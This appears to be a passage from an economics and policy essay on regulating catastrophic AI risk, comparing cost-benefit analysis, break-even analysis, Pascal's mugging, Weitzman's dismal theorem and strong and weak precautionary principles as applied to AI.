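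An official could also refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins replies that she can turn down a bet but not a decision, just as a pedestrian at a crossing must either cross or wait. That is true, but a pedestrian who crosses shows only that she thinks the chance of being hit is low enough, not that she puts it at 0.01%. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that stating probabilities for pandemics or for "our subjection to robots" misleads people, and the need to decide doesn't refute them. It does mean that an official who acts has judged the probability to be above or below some threshold, which is all she needs for many decisions.

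### Pricing a small risk of death

Regulators use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

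Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing the choices they make. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions purchases of bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages people earn for servicing nuclear reactors. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

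By valuing a life at $10 million, the regulator can put her two forecasts on the same scale. The economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% in that case, the overall chance of a catastrophe from rapid progress is 0.7%. If that catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it would be 0.07%, an expected loss of $7,000 per person. Rapid progress would also make the economy a quarter larger in 2050. A 14% chance of that is an expected gain of 3.5%, or about $3,000 a year per person at today's US output of roughly $85,000 a head. These sums leave out everything AI might do if progress is slower, any deaths beyond the first tenth, and any improvement in health. A rule would also change only part of the risk and part of the gain, so she would still have to estimate how much it would reduce each.

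### Jones's calculation and his model

The economist Charles Jones has made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes a life worth $10 million and a 1% risk that AI kills everyone. A person should be willing to pay

1% × $10 million = $100,000

to remove that risk, which is more than a year's output per person. But the $100,000 protects all the remaining years of a life, so people could pay it in instalments. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person, and over ten years to about 12%. Jones rounds this to between 5% and 10% of income. He counts only people alive today.

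Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The comparison shows that a rich country can bear such a cost, but not that the cost was worth bearing. Jones says there is little sense that the 4% was optimal.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and no programme is likely to do that. Jones therefore builds a model of how well spending works. Some of the risk is beyond the reach of money. The rest shrinks as society spends more, but each additional year's worth of GDP removes less than the one before. In his baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that half. After society has spent *n* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

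0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*n*,

so one year's GDP lowers it from 1% to 0.75%. Jones then looks for the level of spending at which another dollar on safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption.

His answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Because nobody knows the true values, he also runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk varies between 0% and 2%, the removable share between none and all, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The average answer is 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% is worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing is best in 33%, mostly because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Stanford GSB (2026), Jones's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion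 a year.

These results are inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life that they start from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable half of the risk, then compares this sum with a share of GDP spent every year for ten years. Spread over the decade, the sum is only 6% of GDP a year. If we correct for this and keep his other baseline values, the first dollar spent on safety buys about 42 cents' worth of risk reduction, and the best amount to spend is zero.

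The correction weakens the finding of at least 1% in most scenarios, because fewer of the random runs would reach that level. In the corrected baseline, spending is still worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. A programme that works better than he assumes could also be worthwhile at a lower risk.

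The least supported input in the model is how well spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, but some safety research might also make AI more capable and so raise it. He sets the strength of the effect by what seems reasonable rather than by measurement. He also treats income growth as fixed, so society can spend income on safety research but can't choose to have less AI. A regulator therefore can't use the model to decide whether to delay a product. Jones studies that choice in a separate model of the tradeoff between faster growth and the risk of extinction.

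### Catastrophe policy without distant generations

Some advocates of spending more on catastrophic risk appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on this argument, because many voters reject its premise and because, with enough future lives at stake, it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

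They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% for the next one. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

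They then price a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

- a reduction of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points;
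- among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average;
- at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion;
- discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion.

The package thus returns about $1.60 for every dollar spent, even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the years of life it saves would be lived by Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, the Department of Transportation's value of life of $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the package returns more than 20 times its cost.

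The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a vast set of worlds that differ wherever we are uncertain about our own, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their estimate is a judgment, and it is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, or about a twentieth as much. The two calculations don't cover the same dangers, and cheap early measures may work unusually well. But a twentyfold difference in estimated effectiveness affects the result much more than whether the risk is 1% or 2%.

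The package also has less to do with AI than it first appears, since it includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance but spends most of its money on biological threats. The pandemic spending has a second justification that doesn't depend on unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, so lowering the annual chance of one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. There is no comparable record of large AI disasters on which to base such an estimate.

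### Break-even analysis

A regulator who distrusts all these probabilities can use break-even analysis, which OMB already recommends for effects that an agency cannot value. If a measure costs *C* and the harm would cost *L*, the measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost when it lowers the probability of the harm by more than *C*/*L*. The regulator then has to judge only whether the reduction is likely to be larger than *C*/*L*.

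If AI killed all 330 million Americans, the loss at $10 million a life would be $3,300 trillion. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year to reduce the risk is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or one in 3,300. Shulman and Thornley allow $10 billion for AI, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance by one in 330,000. The table shows what share of the risk each programme must remove to break even, ignoring discounting and counting only American lives.

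| Chance of extinction without the programme | Share that $10 billion must remove | Share that $1 trillion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 3% | More than the whole risk |

Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.01% could still support the smaller programme if she expects it to remove 3% of the danger. At that level of risk, the larger programme would cost more than its benefits are worth even if it removed all the danger. If two people both put the risk at 1% but disagree about the larger programme, they disagree about whether $1 trillion of research can remove 3% of the danger, which is a narrower and more useful dispute than whether AI will kill everyone.

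Regulators can test promised benefits the same way. Suppose a developer wants to release a system that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. The expected cost to Americans is $33 billion. If the developer says the system will lead to medical treatments worth $330 billion, that outcome must be at least 10% likely to justify the release, and the regulator can ask for evidence that it is.

The research organisation RAND has taken this approach to AI. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025) examines, according to RAND's summary, what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger used analogies with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to build plausible scenarios of AI damage costing from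 millions of dollars to billions or more. RAND returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*.

Scenarios of this size make the method easier to use, because people have seen comparable losses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes that each would fall well below a national catastrophe, but argues that many such incidents could together cancel out much of AI's value. If incidents cost $5 billion each and a safety measure costs $1 billion a year, the measure has to prevent one incident every five years to break even. A regulator could check that against an incident record within a decade. Jackson examines the benefits less closely. He assumes a large gain from AI in all four of the futures he compares and varies only the damage, so his comparison can't show how large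 the gain has to be.

Break-even analysis settles a case only when the plausible values all lie on one side of the threshold. It also becomes less informative as the imagined loss grows, because when *L* is enormous, the threshold *C*/*L* is so small that almost any measure passes. A critic may then suspect that a measure passes only because the imagined disaster is so large.

### Pascal's mugging

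Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave this worry its name in 2007. In his story of "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless the victim gives him five dollars. She is almost certain that he is lying, but if she maximises expected value and gives his claim any fixed probability above zero, he can always name enough deaths to make paying worthwhile. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger promises a vast reward instead. A regulator who multiplies probabilities by stakes of any size is therefore as vulnerable to a developer promising endless abundance as to a campaigner predicting extinction.

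Defenders of expected value can reply that AI catastrophe is too likely to count as Pascal's mugging. The surveyed experts put its probability at a few per cent, higher than the probability of many risks that governments already regulate. This answers the objection only if the experts' estimates have some support, since the mugger could also claim a 5% chance without any evidence.

A more robust reply is to limit what counts as a loss. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the kind Shulman and Thornley recommend, the worst outcome for Americans costs $3,300 trillion, and nobody can raise that figure by telling a more frightening story. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth $3.3 million, which would justify a small research grant but not a ban on a useful technology. If we add a trillion future people and value each life at the same amount, the same reduction is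 worth about $10 billion. The limit protects the regulator by leaving most future generations out of the calculation, and people who care greatly about those generations will think the protection doesn't justify leaving them out.

If she instead ignored every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, her answer would depend on how she divided up the danger. A thousand separate ways for a disaster to happen, each with a chance of one in two million, add up to a risk of about one in 2,000, but she would ignore them all if she examined them one at a time. Phillips-Robins would tell agencies not to dismiss a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. When a decision depends on a very small probability of a very large cost or benefit, he wants them to justify the decision in words as well as numbers.

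Most decisions have tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes on both sides. There is a very small chance that banning a powerful model would prevent human extinction, and a very small chance that it would prevent the discovery of a vaccine that could have stopped an equally deadly pandemic. An analyst who counts only one of these will find an overwhelming case for whichever policy it favours. If she has no evidence that one is more likely than the other, she should probably let the two cancel and decide on the effects she knows more about.

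### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a more technical objection. The mugger has to invent an enormous loss, but Weitzman showed that the expected loss can be infinite in an apparently ordinary economic model, even if no single outcome is infinitely bad.

Such models usually share the assumption behind OMB's 2023 formula, that a dollar is worth more to a poorer person. In a common version, which Jones also uses, a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time a person's income halves. Suppose a catastrophe could halve income once, twice or any number of times, and the probability of *n* halvings is proportional to 1/*n*⁴. To find the average value of an extra dollar after the catastrophe, we multiply each probability by 4^*n* and add:

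4 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1.6 + 3.2 + 6.8 + 16 + 40 + 105 + …

The terms shrink at first but then grow forever, so the sum is infinite. Society should apparently give up almost everything it has now to secure a little extra income after the catastrophe. The sum is infinite because the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. With a bell curve, probabilities eventually fall much faster than the value of a dollar rises, so the sum is finite.

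Weitzman added that fat tails can come from ignorance alone. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, an analyst with limited data has to estimate its width. When she allows for the possibility that it is wider than she estimates, her overall forecast has a fat tail. No finite amount of data entirely removes the problem, and for an unprecedented event she has very little data.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under limited conditions. The value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as income approaches zero, which implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of losing everything. Nobody behaves like that, and societies tolerate small risks of extinction, such as from asteroids, without spending all their income on them. Nordhaus also stressed that society can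 often learn as damage appears and change course. This is much less reassuring for an AI disaster that might unfold in days than for a danger that develops over decades.

Nordhaus's point about limits fits extinction well. In Jones's model, a person's death counts as a loss of 180 years' worth of consumption, so the expected loss is finite. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist, and his own paper uses one that resembles the value of a statistical life. But he still worried that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. In the sum above, stopping at seven halvings, when income has fallen to 1/128 of its present level, gives a total of about 18. Stopping at ten, when it has fallen to 1/1,024, gives about 179, and nobody has the data to determine which stopping point is right.

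Large gains in income don't cause the same difficulty. Jones and the example share an assumption under which unlimited wealth would improve a person's life only as much as losing half her income would worsen it. A regulator who uses this assumption can include even the forecast of 30% annual growth without letting it dominate her analysis. If she counts gains in plain dollars instead, as agencies usually do under the 2003 circular, a small chance of explosive growth can dominate as completely as a small chance of ruin. She would price longer lives with the value of a statistical life, so a credible chance of curing a major disease could offset a considerable risk.

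## The case for precaution when catastrophe is possible and its probability unknown

An expected-value calculation needs at least a rough probability. Supporters of precaution think a regulator can sometimes justify a protective measure without one, if the worst outcome is bad enough and she has some reason to take it seriously. The idea comes partly from experience with substances such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible dangers because nobody had proved a causal link, and by the time scientists did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

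### Weak and strong versions

Every precautionary principle combines a kind of damage, a level of knowledge and a remedy. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* calls these the "tripod". If an activity threatens the stated kind of damage, and the evidence reaches the stated level, the regulator should apply the remedy. Regulators can adjust each part separately. One rule might ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm, while another might require a substitute, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

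The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A measure must still be worth its cost, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, points out that the wording leaves open who bears the burden of proof.

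A strong version of the precautionary principle came from 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists who met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. Their statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under such a rule, an AI developer would lose whenever the evidence was insufficient, whereas in the Benzene case the agency lost. In 2002 the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder went further, telling a US Senate committee that a risky activity should stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto notes that, read literally, this requires complete certainty, which is more than a criminal conviction requires. If developers had to prove their promised cures to the same standard, they could never cite them as a reason for lighter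 rules.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects ranking these principles by strength. This is partly right, because the principles have three adjustable parts. A rule that requires monitoring on mere suspicion is neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker than one that requires a ban on good evidence. But a regulator still needs to know which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which Wingspread specifies and Rio does not.

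Critics say the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because no reasonable person would demand complete certainty before acting. They say the strong version is incoherent, because regulations also carry risks, so the principle would forbid regulations too. The charge of triviality seems overstated, since the EPA cited scientific uncertainty when it declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and it took a Supreme Court case to overturn that decision.

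Incoherence is harder to avoid. Requiring better evidence of harm doesn't remove it, because the precaution's own risks may also meet the higher standard. Steel proposes a consistency test under which a regulator may adopt a precaution only if the version of the principle that justifies it would not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, she should prefer the cheaper ones. If she acts on the mere possibility of catastrophe, she can't ban an AI system, because the ban might cause a catastrophe too. If she requires some scientific evidence, and has it for the system's dangers but not for the ban's, she can consistently ban the system.

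### Gardiner's argument for maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used it to defend a limited form of precaution, an argument Sunstein examines closely. Gardiner imagines two options. With A, you either receive $100 or are shot. With B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. If you knew that A had a 99.99999% chance of paying $100, you might reasonably prefer it, so much of B's appeal comes from not knowing the odds.

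Gardiner took the conditions for using maximin from John Rawls, who had applied the rule to the choice of principles for a just society. Rawls considered it an unusual rule that makes sense when three things are true together:

- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- she cares very little for anything she might gain beyond what maximin guarantees her;
- the other options have possible outcomes that she can hardly accept.

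Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions. The climate's complexity makes the probabilities unreliable, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy.

He also required the outcomes to be realistic, so that only credible threats count. This excludes Pascal's mugger and resembles the European courts' refusal to accept purely hypothetical risks. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged its probability to be trivial, so the regulator needs a rough idea of likelihood before she can use a rule meant for cases where the likelihood is unknown. The requirement still seems workable if she borrows from the American rule of 1986 and asks for credible evidence of each step towards the disaster instead of a numerical probability.

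Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that they reveal little about harder ones. Other rules give the same answer in the easy case, including minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Suppose releasing a model gains 50 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, while banning it yields zero either way. Maximin and minimax regret both favour the ban, the latter because the largest possible regret is 100 for releasing the model and 50 for banning it. If the possible gain is 200, maximin still favours the ban but minimax regret favours release. Gardiner's argument can't show which rule to follow in that case, because it assumes that the gains matter little.

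### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* for reserving the principle for risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible damage to a whole system, such as human extinction. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for dangers that stay local. Where ruin is possible, they would require whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

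They argue partly from repetition. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, doing it once may look reasonable, and so may doing it again. The chance of ruin after *n* repetitions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*,

which is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and more than 99% after 50,000. They also argue that ruin lasts forever and so has an infinite cost. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite cost, is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Doubting the forecasts is no defence in their view. If the models are unreliable, extreme outcomes are more likely than they appear, which is a reason for more caution.

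The argument from repetition assumes that the risk from each new model doesn't fall quickly. If the first model carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and developers halved the risk with each new one, the total would never exceed 1 in 5,000. It is an open question whether developers can do this while making models more capable.

The claim of infinite cost has a more serious problem. Suppose a regulator bans a powerful AI system, and this leaves a small chance that humanity dies in a pandemic the system would have stopped. The ban then also has an infinite expected cost, so the regulator can't compare it with allowing the system. Taleb and colleagues dismiss a similar objection about genetically modified crops. They liken the argument that such crops prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point to simpler remedies for hunger. That is a fair reply when the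 promised benefit is higher income, but it fails when the benefit is itself a lower chance of ruin.

They do worry that measures that add new machinery to prevent a disaster may create systemic dangers of their own, so they would usually prefer to remove the source of the threat. They would also treat technologies differently according to how far damage can spread. They would allow cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power because accidents remain local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants. Sunstein thinks the case against those crops has weakened over time. If so, a regulator can apply the theory carefully and still raise a false alarm, because the theory's only test is whether damage could spread everywhere, and evidence that it hasn't doesn't change the result.

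### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, in what he regards as ascending order of force. The first is that the argument is trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a principle to justify it. Sunstein mostly accepts this. Real precautions are expensive, and he finds it implausible that anyone should care "very little, if anything" about the higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty that an all-out effort against climate change could bring. He thinks the real question is whether to follow maximin even when doing so is very expensive, which would mean abandoning Rawls's condition about gains.

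Economists objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. They argued that it would be absurd to turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth, with a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible, for a certain outcome only slightly better than terrible. Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities that the chooser is supposed not to know. He concedes that the objection can succeed when she knows a range of probabilities. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, maximin still requires her to eliminate it, however much that costs.

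Economists such as Friedman argue that Knightian uncertainty does not exist because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. One reply is that a choice can reveal a person's guess without giving it any basis.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to Gardiner's argument is that pure Knightian uncertainty, where no probabilities can be assigned, is rare. He grants the point but says that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. This is a weak defence of using Gardiner's rule for AI, because the rule doesn't strictly apply once a regulator accepts even a wide range of probabilities from her experts.

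Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of gaining $100 million and a 5% chance of losing $1 billion. Its expected value is $45 million. A risk-avoidant regulator might square the 95%, treating the gain as about 90% likely and the loss as about 10% likely. The project is then worth about −$7 million to her, and she rejects it. This kind of precaution still needs a probability to start from, and the regulator has to defend the extra weight she gives the loss.

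Sunstein argues that even without probabilities, officials can often judge how much worse one worst case is than another and what they would give up to avoid it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, maximin favours a ban because it compares only worst cases, but a society that can easily absorb the loss might sensibly allow the technology. He also imagines a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to remove even one, it might have nothing left for very bad dangers that are 90% likely. Yet he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, where a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

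### Do the possible gains from AI matter little?

Gardiner could describe the cost of cutting emissions as manageable, but the gains at stake in AI may be much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts associate rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy, and few people would say they care very little about that. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But if AI barely raises world growth, as in the scenario based on Acemoglu's work, a restriction would cost far less. Whether AI meets the condition about gains therefore depends on an unverified projection of benefit, so critics who reject extinction forecasts as guesswork can't simply assume that forecasts of abundance are sound.

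A defender of precaution might reply that the gains should be compared with the harm, as Gardiner did when he compared the cost of stabilising emissions with the potential cost of climate change. Even ten years of life are small compared with human extinction. But the same is true of almost any gain, so the condition would hardly ever fail. The regulator would have to give up nearly anything to avoid a realistic threat of extinction, however unlikely.

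Restriction may also carry catastrophic risks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI substantially smarter than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause extinction. They acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. If a halt could lead to a lasting worldwide dictatorship, the regulator has to decide whether that is better or worse than extinction. If a halt could lead to extinction through a pandemic that better AI would have prevented, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin doesn't favor either option. The regulator could exclude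 one of these outcomes as unrealistic only by judging how likely it is.

As Steel reads Gardiner, the argument for precaution also requires the precaution to guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A regulator who halts development in one country could therefore lose the benefits and still face the danger.

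Gardiner's argument most strongly supports measures that users would hardly notice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. It supports a general halt much less, unless AI's benefits turn out to be modest or people can get them some other way.

### Setting precaution by the cost of each error

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, keeps the weak version of precaution and counts the gains it sacrifices. The method comes from signal detection theory, which is used here to decide how strong a warning must be before a regulator acts on it. Suppose she can test products, and harmful ones score higher on average. She restricts any product that scores above a cut-off. Where she should set the cut-off depends on the ratio

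*R* = (chance it is harmless × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of a missed hazard).

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision in the same circumstances.

When *R* is very small, missed hazards do so much harm that the regulator should restrict the product after almost any test result, so she should stop it now rather than wait for the test. When *R* is very large, she should allow the product after almost any result, so it can proceed. When *R* is in between, the result could change her decision, so she should wait and monitor.

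The size of the middle zone depends on how well the tests work. The table applies Kaivanto's equations, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. A product falls in the stop zone if the best cut-off is so low that fewer than about 0.4% of harmless products would escape restriction. Kaivanto uses this tolerance for illustration.

| How often a harmful product outscores a harmless one | Stop if *R* is below | Proceed if *R* is above |
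|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 76% | 0.043 | 23 |
| 92% | 0.0007 | 1,500 |

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and missing the danger would cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. Then *R* = 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 100) = 0.19. With the poorest test the regulator should stop the model, and with either of the others she should wait and monitor. If the chance of danger is only 0.5%, *R* is about 2, and with the poorest test she should let the model proceed. Bad tests therefore make the decision depend almost entirely on her prior estimates, which may or may not favour precaution. If the tests were worthless, she would compare the expected costs of the two errors. Kaivanto expects people who distrust the science to split for this reason, with some demanding a shutdown and others the removal of all restrictions.

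The method needs a lot of information. The regulator must first choose a specific measure, because the loss from a false alarm depends on which one she chooses. She then has to estimate the losses from being right and from being wrong, including any new dangers the measure creates. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, for example, some of the replacements proved toxic in animal tests, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. She also needs to know how likely the product is to be harmful and how accurate her tests are. All the losses must be finite, so she can't follow Taleb and colleagues in treating ruin as an infinite loss.

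Although the method is the most carefully specified form of precaution, it requires a probability of harm, so it can't help under pure Knightian uncertainty. General-purpose AI models prompt the most fear, but Kaivanto concludes that the method doesn't work for them either, because people can use them in so many ways, including criminal ones, that nobody can list the possible costs. The method suits an application with a known purpose, such as an AI medical device, which a firm can try out in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of limited length and scale. The trial limits the damage from either error while the regulator learns what the costs are.

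### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the statement in October 2025. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Acemoglu.

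The proposed ban on superintelligence applies a strong precautionary principle. It treats serious concern about harms ranging from economic disempowerment to human extinction as enough to justify prohibition. Opponents of superintelligence don't have to show that it would be dangerous, because development stays illegal until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This standard of proof is a little lower than Blackwelder's, since a broad consensus allows for some doubt and a few dissenters. The demand for public support goes beyond precaution, because it could keep the ban in place even if every scientist agreed that the technology was safe.

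The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures and denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). He has a point, since developers could in principle satisfy the condition. But the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how to measure their agreement, so a developer can't know what evidence would be enough.

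The signatories can answer the worry about lost gains by pointing out that they would prohibit only superintelligence. Hardin says that leading figures want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. If such tools can deliver most of the promised cures, the prohibition would sacrifice little and come much closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions. But the claim that they can is also an unverified projection, and the signatories would have to support it with the same kind of evidence they ask of developers.

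Enforcing the prohibition could make it considerably broader. Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. Governments would also restrict some AI research and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades. The limits are low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system requires, so a ban aimed at superintelligence would probably also stop many models that fall far short of it.

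Scher and colleagues defend this sacrifice by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their argument still relies on a probability, and would persuade few people who put the chance of extinction at 0.01%.

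## The case for demanding demonstrated evidence before restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, whereas the Wingspread statement put it on whoever proposes the risky activity. They think the state owes the people it restricts reasons they could accept, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe don't provide them. A worldwide halt to AI development, for example, would bind even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01%.

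### Reasons a sceptic could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the principle that beliefs that reasonable people can reject don't justify limits on freedom. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the first in a series of essays for policymakers, compares forecasters with someone giving odds on the Kentucky Derby. A tipster doesn't have to explain his odds, because listeners can ignore them, but an official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the citizens who have to obey the resulting law. She depends on the forecaster for that explanation. They think forecasters of human extinction from AI can't provide one, because these forecasters have neither similar past events nor a reliable model to work from.

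An explanation matters more when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. A ban on publishing model weights, for example, would require companies and researchers who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also underestimate the danger, but they decline to examine that possibility. They argue that the high estimates need defending because people are using them to justify limits on freedom.

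The principle would block far too many restrictions if any unconvinced sceptic could veto them. In the 1970s, manufacturers of lead additives disputed the danger of leaded petrol, but the court in *Ethyl* still let the EPA act on incomplete data. The principle is more plausible if it requires only evidence that sceptics can inspect and challenge, which the EPA had.

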